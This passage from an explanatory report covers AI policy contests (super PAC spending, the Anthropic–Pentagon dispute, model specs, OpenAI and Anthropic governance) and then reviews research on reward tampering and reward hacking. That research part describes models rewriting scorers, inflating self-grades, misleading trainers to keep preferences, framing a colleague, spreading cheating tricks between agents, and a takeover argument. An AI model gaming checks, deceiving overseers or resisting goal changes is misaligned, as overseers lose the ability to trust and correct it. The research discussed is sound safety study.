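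A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit that, in the company's words, "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, denied that it was an Anthropic tool and said it had raised $30 million elsewhere before the company's gift.

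AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the researcher Molly White that Stan cites. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had already raised much more, over $140 million, though that figure may include groups and activities outside White's count.

#### One primary in New York

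Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who led the work on the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Stan reports slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

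Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act. Carson said before the vote that he was comfortable with either man: "We win either way." The result would therefore make only a small difference to AI policy (d in the formula), and the winner would have only one of the House's 435 votes.

The spending makes more sense as an attempt to influence other politicians. Bores warned that it would deter legislators elsewhere from regulating AI. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores, said he was responding to threats to make examples of candidates like Bores. Leading the Future said instead that it supported regulation by Congress, and that Anthropic and its investors were trying to buy Bores a seat.

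If Leading the Future meant to frighten other legislators, Public First's money weakened the threat. Someone who proposes an AI bill after this race can expect powerful opponents, but may also expect more than $10 million in help. The sponsor still lost, though, and that may be enough to deter a cautious legislator.

#### The November results

Leading the Future avoided most close races after the primary. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was in South Carolina's Senate election, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, had called her "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan also cites, most Republicans with money from either network lost. Many of them would probably have lost anyway, because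 it was a very good year for Democrats.

The networks' earlier success was not much better evidence of influence, because a group can build a strong record by supporting favourites. By summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors had copied, won all 74 races where it backed the favourite but only ten of 18 competitive ones.

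Donations to likely winners may still buy goodwill, and Fairshake's earlier victories made members of Congress afraid of it. But candidates had little reason to advertise a connection with AI in 2026. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Fortune (2026) reported that advertisements run by AI and cryptocurrency groups in the Illinois primaries mostly promised to fight Trump and only occasionally mentioned the groups' industries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

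#### The contest moves inside Congress

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for majority leader, the post that controls the Senate's agenda. On November 19 the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) released a letter asking both men for a plan to regulate AI from their first day. John Hickenlooper suggested a select committee on AI and asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

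*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes Van Hollen's proposal for a joint committee and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. The new committee could take AI away from committees whose members have long-standing ties to technology companies, or it could give the companies one obvious place to lobby.

The Democrats still cannot pass a federal AI law alone. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes they need to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Republicans will probably ask for preemption of state AI laws in return for their support. Until a bill passes, those laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

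### The Pentagon as a customer

A government can also influence AI through what it agrees to buy. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms barred some uses of its model, Claude. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic accepted nearly all military uses but wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

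Amodei argued that today's models were not reliable enough to control such weapons and could endanger soldiers and civilians. His main concern about surveillance was that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life, which a promise to obey the law would not rule out.

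The Pentagon said it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but it objected to letting a supplier decide. On this view, elected governments and their officers answer for military decisions, so a commander should not have to ask a company whether an operation fits its terms of service. A vague exception might also cause a dispute in an emergency. Both sides' arguments have force, since Anthropic was asking for limits that Congress had not imposed, and the Pentagon wanted the public to rely on laws written before anyone could analyse so much data so cheaply.

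On February 27, after Anthropic refused to give up the exceptions, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors as well as its own contract. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that accepted use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said that its contract and its control of the software would enforce similar limits.

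OpenAI's agreement weakened Anthropic's position because the Pentagon could get a comparable product elsewhere. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same exceptions, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse them. But each company could win business by accepting terms that another refused.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2 to 1.

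*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explains that the appeals majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's influence over how its models behave was a security risk. Anthropic had argued that it could neither change nor switch off a model running on the military's own classified systems. However, the military needs updated models, which Anthropic trains.

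On that reasoning, almost any developer could pose the same risk, since they all train their models and decide what those models should refuse. The government could then largely choose which companies to punish. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so the company remained subject to one designation despite having won on the other.

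### Documents that tell models how to behave

Developers make many of the rules that users notice most, such as those on when a model refuses a request or how it discusses politics. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, ranks OpenAI's own highest rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then those from users. A business can make the model discuss only cooking, for example, but it cannot remove a prohibition set by OpenAI's highest rules.

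Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. In January 2026 it replaced an earlier list of principles with a long explanation of the character and priorities it wants Claude to have, and why. Anthropic uses the document in training, so amending it can change how later models behave. The company had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, but its own staff decided what to include.

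Both companies can amend their documents without anyone else's consent. In the terms used for the fishery, they write the operational rules and control the collective-choice rule. Compliance is imperfect because a developer can only train a model to follow the text, and a well-written clause about honesty has little value if the model still deceives people.

#### What public input has changed

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tested a more democratic method in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

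The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's and emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less social bias in nine categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's text. Anthropic did not adopt the whole document, but when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights.

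In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests. It compared their rankings with what its Model Spec would recommend and drafted amendments where the two disagreed. It adopted some of the amendments and set others aside.

In both projects the public could only advise. The developer chose the questions, selected the participants and kept the power to reject the results. Control over the questions matters even if the company is sincere, because people who are asked to rank a set of answers cannot propose others. A binding public vote would also have problems, because a majority could vote for rules that harm a minority, and few voters would know how a change in wording affects a model's training.

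Governments try to influence model behaviour through the other contests over rule-setting authority. The December 2025 executive order directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". If the courts accepted a broad reading of that override, states could demand less of models, and developers and federal officials would have more say over how models behave.

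### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Whoever controls an AI developer can rewrite the document that sets out how its models should behave, accept or refuse a military contract, and decide which political groups to fund. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still had full formal control of the business. Investors could earn limited profits but had no right to choose directors.

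On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

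The board had all the legal power, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff. Microsoft's offer made employees' threat to leave believable, since they could have continued similar work under Altman. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Money alone does not explain the revolt, since some employees were surely loyal to Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly.

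#### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In a restructuring completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new for-profit company. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the rest.

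The Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors, which gives it far more control than its share of the profits would normally bring. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The attorneys general obtained these commitments before agreeing not to oppose the plan. But when the restructuring took effect, most members of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board. Because they oversee their own decisions, they may be slow to remove directors, and staff could again threaten to leave if they did.

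Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, tried both to buy control of it and to win control in court. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest, and the board refused. In his lawsuit, he accused Altman and others of betraying the charitable purpose he had donated money to support. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The decision left the new structure in place without settling whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises.

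#### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose some of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Their power grew in stages, and by April 2026 they had appointed four of the seven directors, so the investors who own most of the shares do not elect a majority of the board.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects shareholders if the trustees behave recklessly, but it also makes the trust weakest when nearly all the investors oppose it. No public dispute has yet forced investors and trustees to test their powers against each other, so the trustees' appointments are little evidence of how the trust would work in a serious conflict.

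### When authority was worth more than the deal

The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its annualized revenue was about $14 billion, so the full $200 million contract, even if paid in a single year, would have been less than 1.5 percent of revenue. Anthropic risked much more than the contract to keep two uses of Claude forbidden. The Pentagon said it wanted neither use, yet it gave up a supplier it already relied on. Both sides cared more about who would decide future uses than about the immediate sale, although Anthropic may also have valued its reputation with customers and staff.

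In New York, $21 million was far too much to pay for one House vote when both candidates supported the same law. Bores told NOTUS that $100 million in political spending was like a venture capital investment for the industry, because the returns "could be trillions". Potential returns that large explain why donors would accept poor odds, but they do not mean that donors valued control at trillions. Like the energy companies in Kang's study, the donors were buying only a small change in the chance of a favourable law.

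Control of OpenAI is harder to judge. The nonprofit turned down an offer of $97.4 billion, but eight months later its 26 percent share alone was worth about $130 billion, so refusing was also the better financial choice. In 2023, bringing Altman back protected both the employees' share sale and the leadership they wanted. There is no price for the final say over behaviour documents, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered to sell it. The closest case is Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions for the Pentagon.

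## AI systems that can influence their own reward or oversight

A document about how a model should behave has an effect only if training makes the model follow it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward signal, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward signal works like an operational rule for the system in training, since it determines which behaviour is reinforced. The developer has the authority to change that rule, but a system that can affect its own scoring also has some de facto power over it.

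### Where influence can enter

Suppose a developer is training a model to write programs and asks for one that sorts lists of numbers. A test runs the model's program on three lists, and the model receives a reward of 1 if all three come out in order and 0 otherwise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides such a process into a program that calculates the reward, a way of gathering information for it and, often, a way for people to update it. A system could influence any of these, or the decision to keep the system running.

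| Part of the process | Normal role | How a system could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring program | Turns a result into a number | Rewrite the program or its output |
| Data | Tells the scoring program what happened | Supply false readings or files |
| Person giving feedback | Rates answers and corrects the scoring | Flatter, mislead or avoid that person |
| Decision to retrain or stop | Changes or ends the system's behaviour | Hide faults or obstruct the change |

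A model can influence the people who give it feedback without planning to. Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more accurate. When raters miss errors, they reward persuasive answers even if those answers are wrong.

Developers try to close these openings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each submitted program in a separate environment, so that changes a model makes to its own workspace cannot reach the scorer. A second model inspects the programs that pass, and any it classifies as a successful cheat earns zero. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. Some repaired broken tasks, and others closed leaks. One public collection had returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had left the correct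 answer in a project's version history.

### Gaming a rule or changing it

A model asked to write a sorting program can earn full marks if it learns which three lists the test uses and submits a program that returns three memorised answers instead of sorting. This games a fixed rule, because the test works as written but its author did not foresee the trick. The model could instead submit an extra file that makes the testing software report every failure as a pass. This changes the scoring itself, which Everitt and colleagues call reward tampering.

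If the developer responds with a fourth list, the memorised answers stop working, but the extra file still turns any failure into a pass until someone removes it. A system that controls the scorer therefore also benefits on tests that nobody has written yet.

Some cases fall between gaming and tampering. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The car corrupts the information that the scoring program receives but doesn't change the program itself. They count this as tampering but accept that it is also a kind of gaming. Many researchers use "reward hacking" for both, so a high rate of reward hacking may not mean that a model changed any rule.

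### When altering the scorer pays

Suppose honest work earns an AI agent 0.6 a step on average. The agent can instead spend three steps altering the scorer, during which it earns nothing, and then collect the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. Over T steps, honest work brings 0.6T and altering the scorer brings T − 3. Altering it pays if

T − 3 > 0.6T, or T > 7.5

| Steps | Honest work | Altering the scorer |
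|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 17 |
| 100 | 60 | 97 |

Control of the scorer is worth more over a longer horizon, just as control of the quota rule is worth more when it lasts. An agent gains less from it if honest work already scores well. If that work yielded a reward of 0.9 per step, the agent would need more than 30 steps to recover what it gave up to gain control.

The risk of discovery matters even more. Suppose the developer has a 30 percent chance of catching the agent, in which case it gets no reward for the whole task. Altering the scorer then yields 0.7(T − 3) on average, and the break-even point rises from 7.5 steps to 21. At a 40 percent chance, altering the scorer is never the better choice, however long the task.

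Models cheat less when cheating is harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on the word game Wordle, with the solution in a file hidden at six levels of difficulty. The average rate of cheating fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the models always read the file when it was trivially easy to find and never did at any harder level. This is consistent with cheating depending on whether the benefit justifies the effort, but the models may have just failed to find the file. The test also measured gaming by reading an answer, and altering a scorer might require different skills.

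Africa and Ting (2025) prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that an agent gets more reward on average, over any time horizon, by manipulating the measurement of its reward than by working honestly, provided that manipulation always yields the maximum reward and honest work always yields less on average. They then trained two small language models under three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward.

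In an experiment by Africa and Ting, Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries and graded itself for reward. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With outside scoring, both were about 0.20. Self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The gap fell to about 0.20 when the models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Africa and Ting gave the models control of the reward, so the experiment does not test whether a model would take control that its developer was trying to keep.

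### Tracing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects, to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. The event must therefore lie on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward.

In the ordinary case, two chains lead to the reward:

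action → state of the world → reward

action → scoring rule → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the first chain. The agent gains nothing by influencing the scoring rule, however capable it becomes, if the design removes every chain that runs through the rule. If such a chain remains, the agent may have an incentive to tamper, but this can't be determined from the diagram alone. For example, the agent would have no reason to tamper with a rule that already gives the maximum reward in every situation.

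They illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the rule. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both to +1 and collects everything.

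### From an incentive to a takeover

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably act on this incentive, with disastrous results. In its main example, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: its reward could depend on the number the box displays or on the number the camera reads.

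The argument has six premises:

1. The agent can think of explanations for its reward at least as well as a person can, so it considers both.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. A test that separates the two explanations is cheap. The agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera and see what reward arrives.
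5. An agent with enough ways to act can probably find some way to control its reward, unless there is a theoretical reason why it cannot.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

If the card brings a reward of 1, the agent learns that it should control what the camera sees, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from interfering. More protection always makes the reward slightly safer, so the agent can always use more energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

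The conclusion is no more certain than its least certain premise. Training could give an agent a strong bias towards the intended explanation, especially if the agent has learned from human writing what people usually mean by a good result. The experiment with the card is also risky for the agent, because developers might notice it and shut the agent down. But the agent would need only one test that has little downside and goes unnoticed, and a developer cannot easily rule out every such test.

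Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and have concerns about all of them. The remedies include imitation of human behaviour and myopia, which means making an agent optimise only for the near future. Myopia would work in the 7.5-step example, because an agent that looks only five steps ahead does better by working honestly. But it would also stop the agent from doing useful work that takes more than five steps to produce results.

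### Do trained systems want reward?

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that plans to obtain reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes that training normally produces such an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For example, it would choose to receive the reward for eating pizza over eating the pizza.

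In Turner's view, reward is a tool for adjusting the system and need not become what the system seeks. Each high score strengthens whatever computation led to it, so a system that earns reward by eating pizza may end up seeking pizza. If the system never alters the scorer during training, high scores won't strengthen the tendency to alter it.

In the 7.5-step example, a planner with ten steps can compare 7 with 6 and alter the scorer on its first attempt. A system that learns only from what it has already tried must first take three unrewarded steps in a row by chance, and training may well discourage those steps before the system reaches the reward that follows.

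Turner limits the claim to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world. Even these methods could produce a system that has learned to plan for reward. Turner therefore shows that training does not automatically produce reward-seeking, but not how often it does.

Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, and their models still learned to inflate their grades. This is compatible with Turner's view, because inflating grades brought high rewards and training reinforced that behavior, whether or not the models were optimizing for reward. The same process could produce tampering wherever a system can easily discover it by chance. Turner's objection is more reassuring about tampering that takes several unrewarded steps.

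### Judging the future by present goals

A different objection applies even to agents that plan. If an agent values diamonds and judges every possible future by its current goal, it will not rewrite its scoring rule to reward rocks, because a future full of rocks is worthless by that goal. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for agents that could rewrite their own code.

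But the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to stop people from changing its goal. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals unless someone explicitly counteracts this tendency. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists a change that would make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

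Suppose the robot expects to play ten games of chess a day for 100 days, and its owner wants it to spend half that time on checkers. The robot would then play 500 fewer games of chess, which is a loss by its present goal. It would therefore be better off giving up anything less than 50 days of play to prevent the change. The elite that rejected constitutional monarchy reasoned the same way, judging the reform by what the next decision-makers would do.

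Omohundro allows for exceptions. A system that expected its owner to shut it down might accept a partial change of goals, and one that had become very poor might agree to promote a company's products for payment. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that a real language model sometimes misled its trainers when it expected training to change its preferences.

Everitt and colleagues respond to Omohundro by distinguishing two kinds of agent that evaluate the future by their current goals. The first takes into account that a change of goal would alter its later actions, while the second plans as if it would always follow its current goal. A chess robot of the second kind expects 1,000 games of chess whether or not its owner intervenes, so it has no incentive to resist. The table shows how each kind of agent behaves on the grid of rocks and diamonds.

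| Agent | Best behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Switches both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present goal and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present goal and ignores future changes | Leaves the switches alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn the user's intended goal | Visits the user early and then collects diamonds |

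An agent that ignores future changes to its goal lets people correct it, but it will not protect that goal from accidental damage. An agent that tries to learn what the user wants may seek information in harmful ways, for example by interrogating the user.

These results also depend on assumptions, including that the scoring rule affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can see the rule, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate, much as a company can win users by giving up control of its protocol. An agent that judges by its present goals may also still corrupt the information it receives. In another version of the grid, an agent can cover its camera with pictures of diamonds and collect reward for those. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on what the camera shows, but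 the scoring program would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which may be very hard.

### Does learned gaming spread to other misconduct?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that a model that learns a shortcut on one task can come to pursue whatever an evaluator will reward, and sometimes to deceive the evaluator strategically. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks went on, in other tests, to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Outsiders could not tell how far the result depended on Anthropic's private models and training methods.

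In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. They left three known weaknesses in the scoring of a set of programming problems. In one version, the prompt described ways to exploit these weaknesses but told the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the exploits. The researchers then ran six tests of misconduct. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could win a larger role by inventing a rule violation by a human colleague.

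When the prompt described the tricks, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, but the highest average misconduct rate that Golechha and colleagues list for these runs was 6.4 percent. Only two models learned to cheat from the documents alone, and their average misconduct rates ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. The 12.8 percent came almost entirely from one test, in which the model framed its colleague in 65 percent of trials. It misbehaved in no more than 5.5 percent of trials on any other test. A comparison model given the same training without the weaknesses also became slightly more prone to misconduct, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

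Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in another open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described the cheating tricks in the prompt. They trained the model five times under each condition and combined ten measures of misconduct into a score from 0 to 1. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than those that did not. But when the prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat and scored about the same as models that had never learned to. The spread from cheating to other misconduct may therefore depend on whether the model learns cheating as a violation or as something its developer permits. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models.

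Jose and Stastny also used about 56,000 invented documents to try to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable. The model then spoke more favourably about cheating, but after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55. The documents had already raised its score on one test before the model learned to cheat, which accounts for part of the difference. A model's statements about a rule can evidently be a poor guide to how later training will change the model.

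In an OpenAI experiment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated on tests. The cheating did not spread to other misconduct on their main test, where the model scored 0 percent, but an internal pattern that they associate with a "toxic persona" became more active. The model had copied examples instead of discovering that cheating was rewarded, so this result is not directly comparable with the others.

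The experiments show that models readily learn to game a weak scorer and that this sometimes leads to other misconduct, though how often varies greatly between models and tests. The experimental settings make real-world rates hard to estimate. The researchers usually told the models about the tricks in advance, and some tests offered an unusually obvious opportunity to do wrong. Other AI models judged much of the behaviour, and most of the open models were far smaller than leading commercial systems. But the opportunity to cheat is realistic, as the leaks in Avalon-M1's training tasks show.

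These experiments also differ from the theory of tampering in how long the model's control lasts. A file that fakes test results usually affects one task, and the next task begins with a clean scorer. The model gains a single undeserved score and has no lasting control to protect. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would spend effort to keep control of its scorer for longer.

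#### Whether a rule against gaming helps

Developers can train a model on a document that forbids cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether such a rule survives later training that rewards cheating. They taught a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation, and then trained it on coding tasks where cheating was rewarded.

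Without the constitution, the model's rate of cheating on a separate coding test rose from 3 to 38 percent. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. The constitution still had some effect, since these models cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the coding exercises. A developer who writes a rule but rewards breaking it can expect the model to break the rule on tasks similar to the training.

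Cheating can also start before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used mathematical puzzles in which a model could find the answer or alter the program that checked it. Models picked up cheating from earlier training data, did it much more once reinforcement learning rewarded it, and went on to cheat on new kinds of task.

#### From one agent to another

Agents that work together can pass on ways of cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model until it often cheated by adding a file that changed how test results were reported. They then gave its passing programs to other models as examples for different tasks. They counted a case as cheating only if the new program contained a known trick, passed a weak test and failed a stricter one.

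| Model that received the examples | Cheating with three examples | Cheating with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the open models that received the examples almost never copied the trick, perhaps because they could not recognise or reproduce it. The file looks like a normal part of a testing setup, so a capable model might reuse it without intending to cheat. A second small model had learned to end the test early instead, which looks out of place in a program, and other models copied this trick less often. In some chains of agents working on hard problems, the cheating continued after the agent that first cheated had left, and the justifications in the code became more persuasive. Reviews by the agent that wrote the code or by a separate agent reduced the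 cheating, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

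## Experiments in which AI agents write their own rules

In a newer group of experiments, agents built on language models write rules for one another, vote on them and are sometimes bound by the results. This differs from gaming a scorer, where a model gets round a rule that people wrote. An agent may seek authority because it expects to gain from it later, but it may also be just using authority that the researchers gave it or doing whatever the prompt rewards. All three can look the same in a transcript, so telling them apart depends largely on what each experiment allowed the agents to do.

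### One market under five sets of rules

Authority over rules is worth having only if the rules change what the agents receive. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether they do by holding a small market fixed and changing only the trading rules. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible combined gain was 120, reached when the three buyers with the highest values traded with the three sellers with the lowest costs. Four models each played ten markets of five periods under every trading rule, for a total of 1,000 market periods.

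| Trading rule | How it works | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price, and software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in random order and accept an existing offer or post a new one | 71.5% |
| Posted offer | Sellers post fixed prices and buyers choose | 66.5% |
| Posted bid | Buyers post fixed prices and sellers choose | 66.2% |
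| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each propose one price | 56.4% |

The rules also changed who gained more. Buyers received 83.7 percent of the gains (roughly 67 a period) when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3 percent (roughly 11 a period) when buyers posted them. The power to choose between these two rules would therefore be worth about 55 a period to the buyers, nearly half of everything at stake.

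In Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets, whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer gains from it. Surprisingly, the AI agents posted such generous prices that the other side kept most of the surplus. A buyer who relied on the standard theory to choose the rule would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

The effect of a rule also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 percent of the possible gain in the call market and 35 percent in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 64 percent in the call market and 81 percent in the double auction. The experiment used one set of values and costs. Its results show that authority over the trading rule would have been valuable to the agents, but they could not choose or change the rule, so the experiment did not test whether they would have wanted that authority.

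### Laws written as programs

In a fishery experiment described in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five AI agents make their own laws while sharing a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 fish a round and can save any surplus, and an agent that runs short leaves the game for good. Fish left in the lake double each round up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can yield half its capacity every round. At a capacity of 100, the lake can yield 50 fish a round, and the five agents need 35. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56 and the yield to 28, exactly enough for four agents.

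After each catch the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents, spend from a common treasury or expel someone. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and returns any errors, which the agent that proposed it has two chances to fix. The agents then vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round, so compliance (e in the value formula) is close to 1. The agents can repeal or amend laws but cannot change the voting rule. Expulsion is their only way to change who makes the laws, because an expelled agent no longer votes.

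Rehm ran eight models five times each under every condition. A run counted as a success if the community lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled members.

| Condition | Success without laws | Success with laws passed by majority |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant (yield of 50) | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight (yield falls to 32.5) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal (yield falls to 28) | 0% | 2.5% |

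Self-government appears to have helped when fish were plentiful, although the improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

#### Voting down the laws that would have worked

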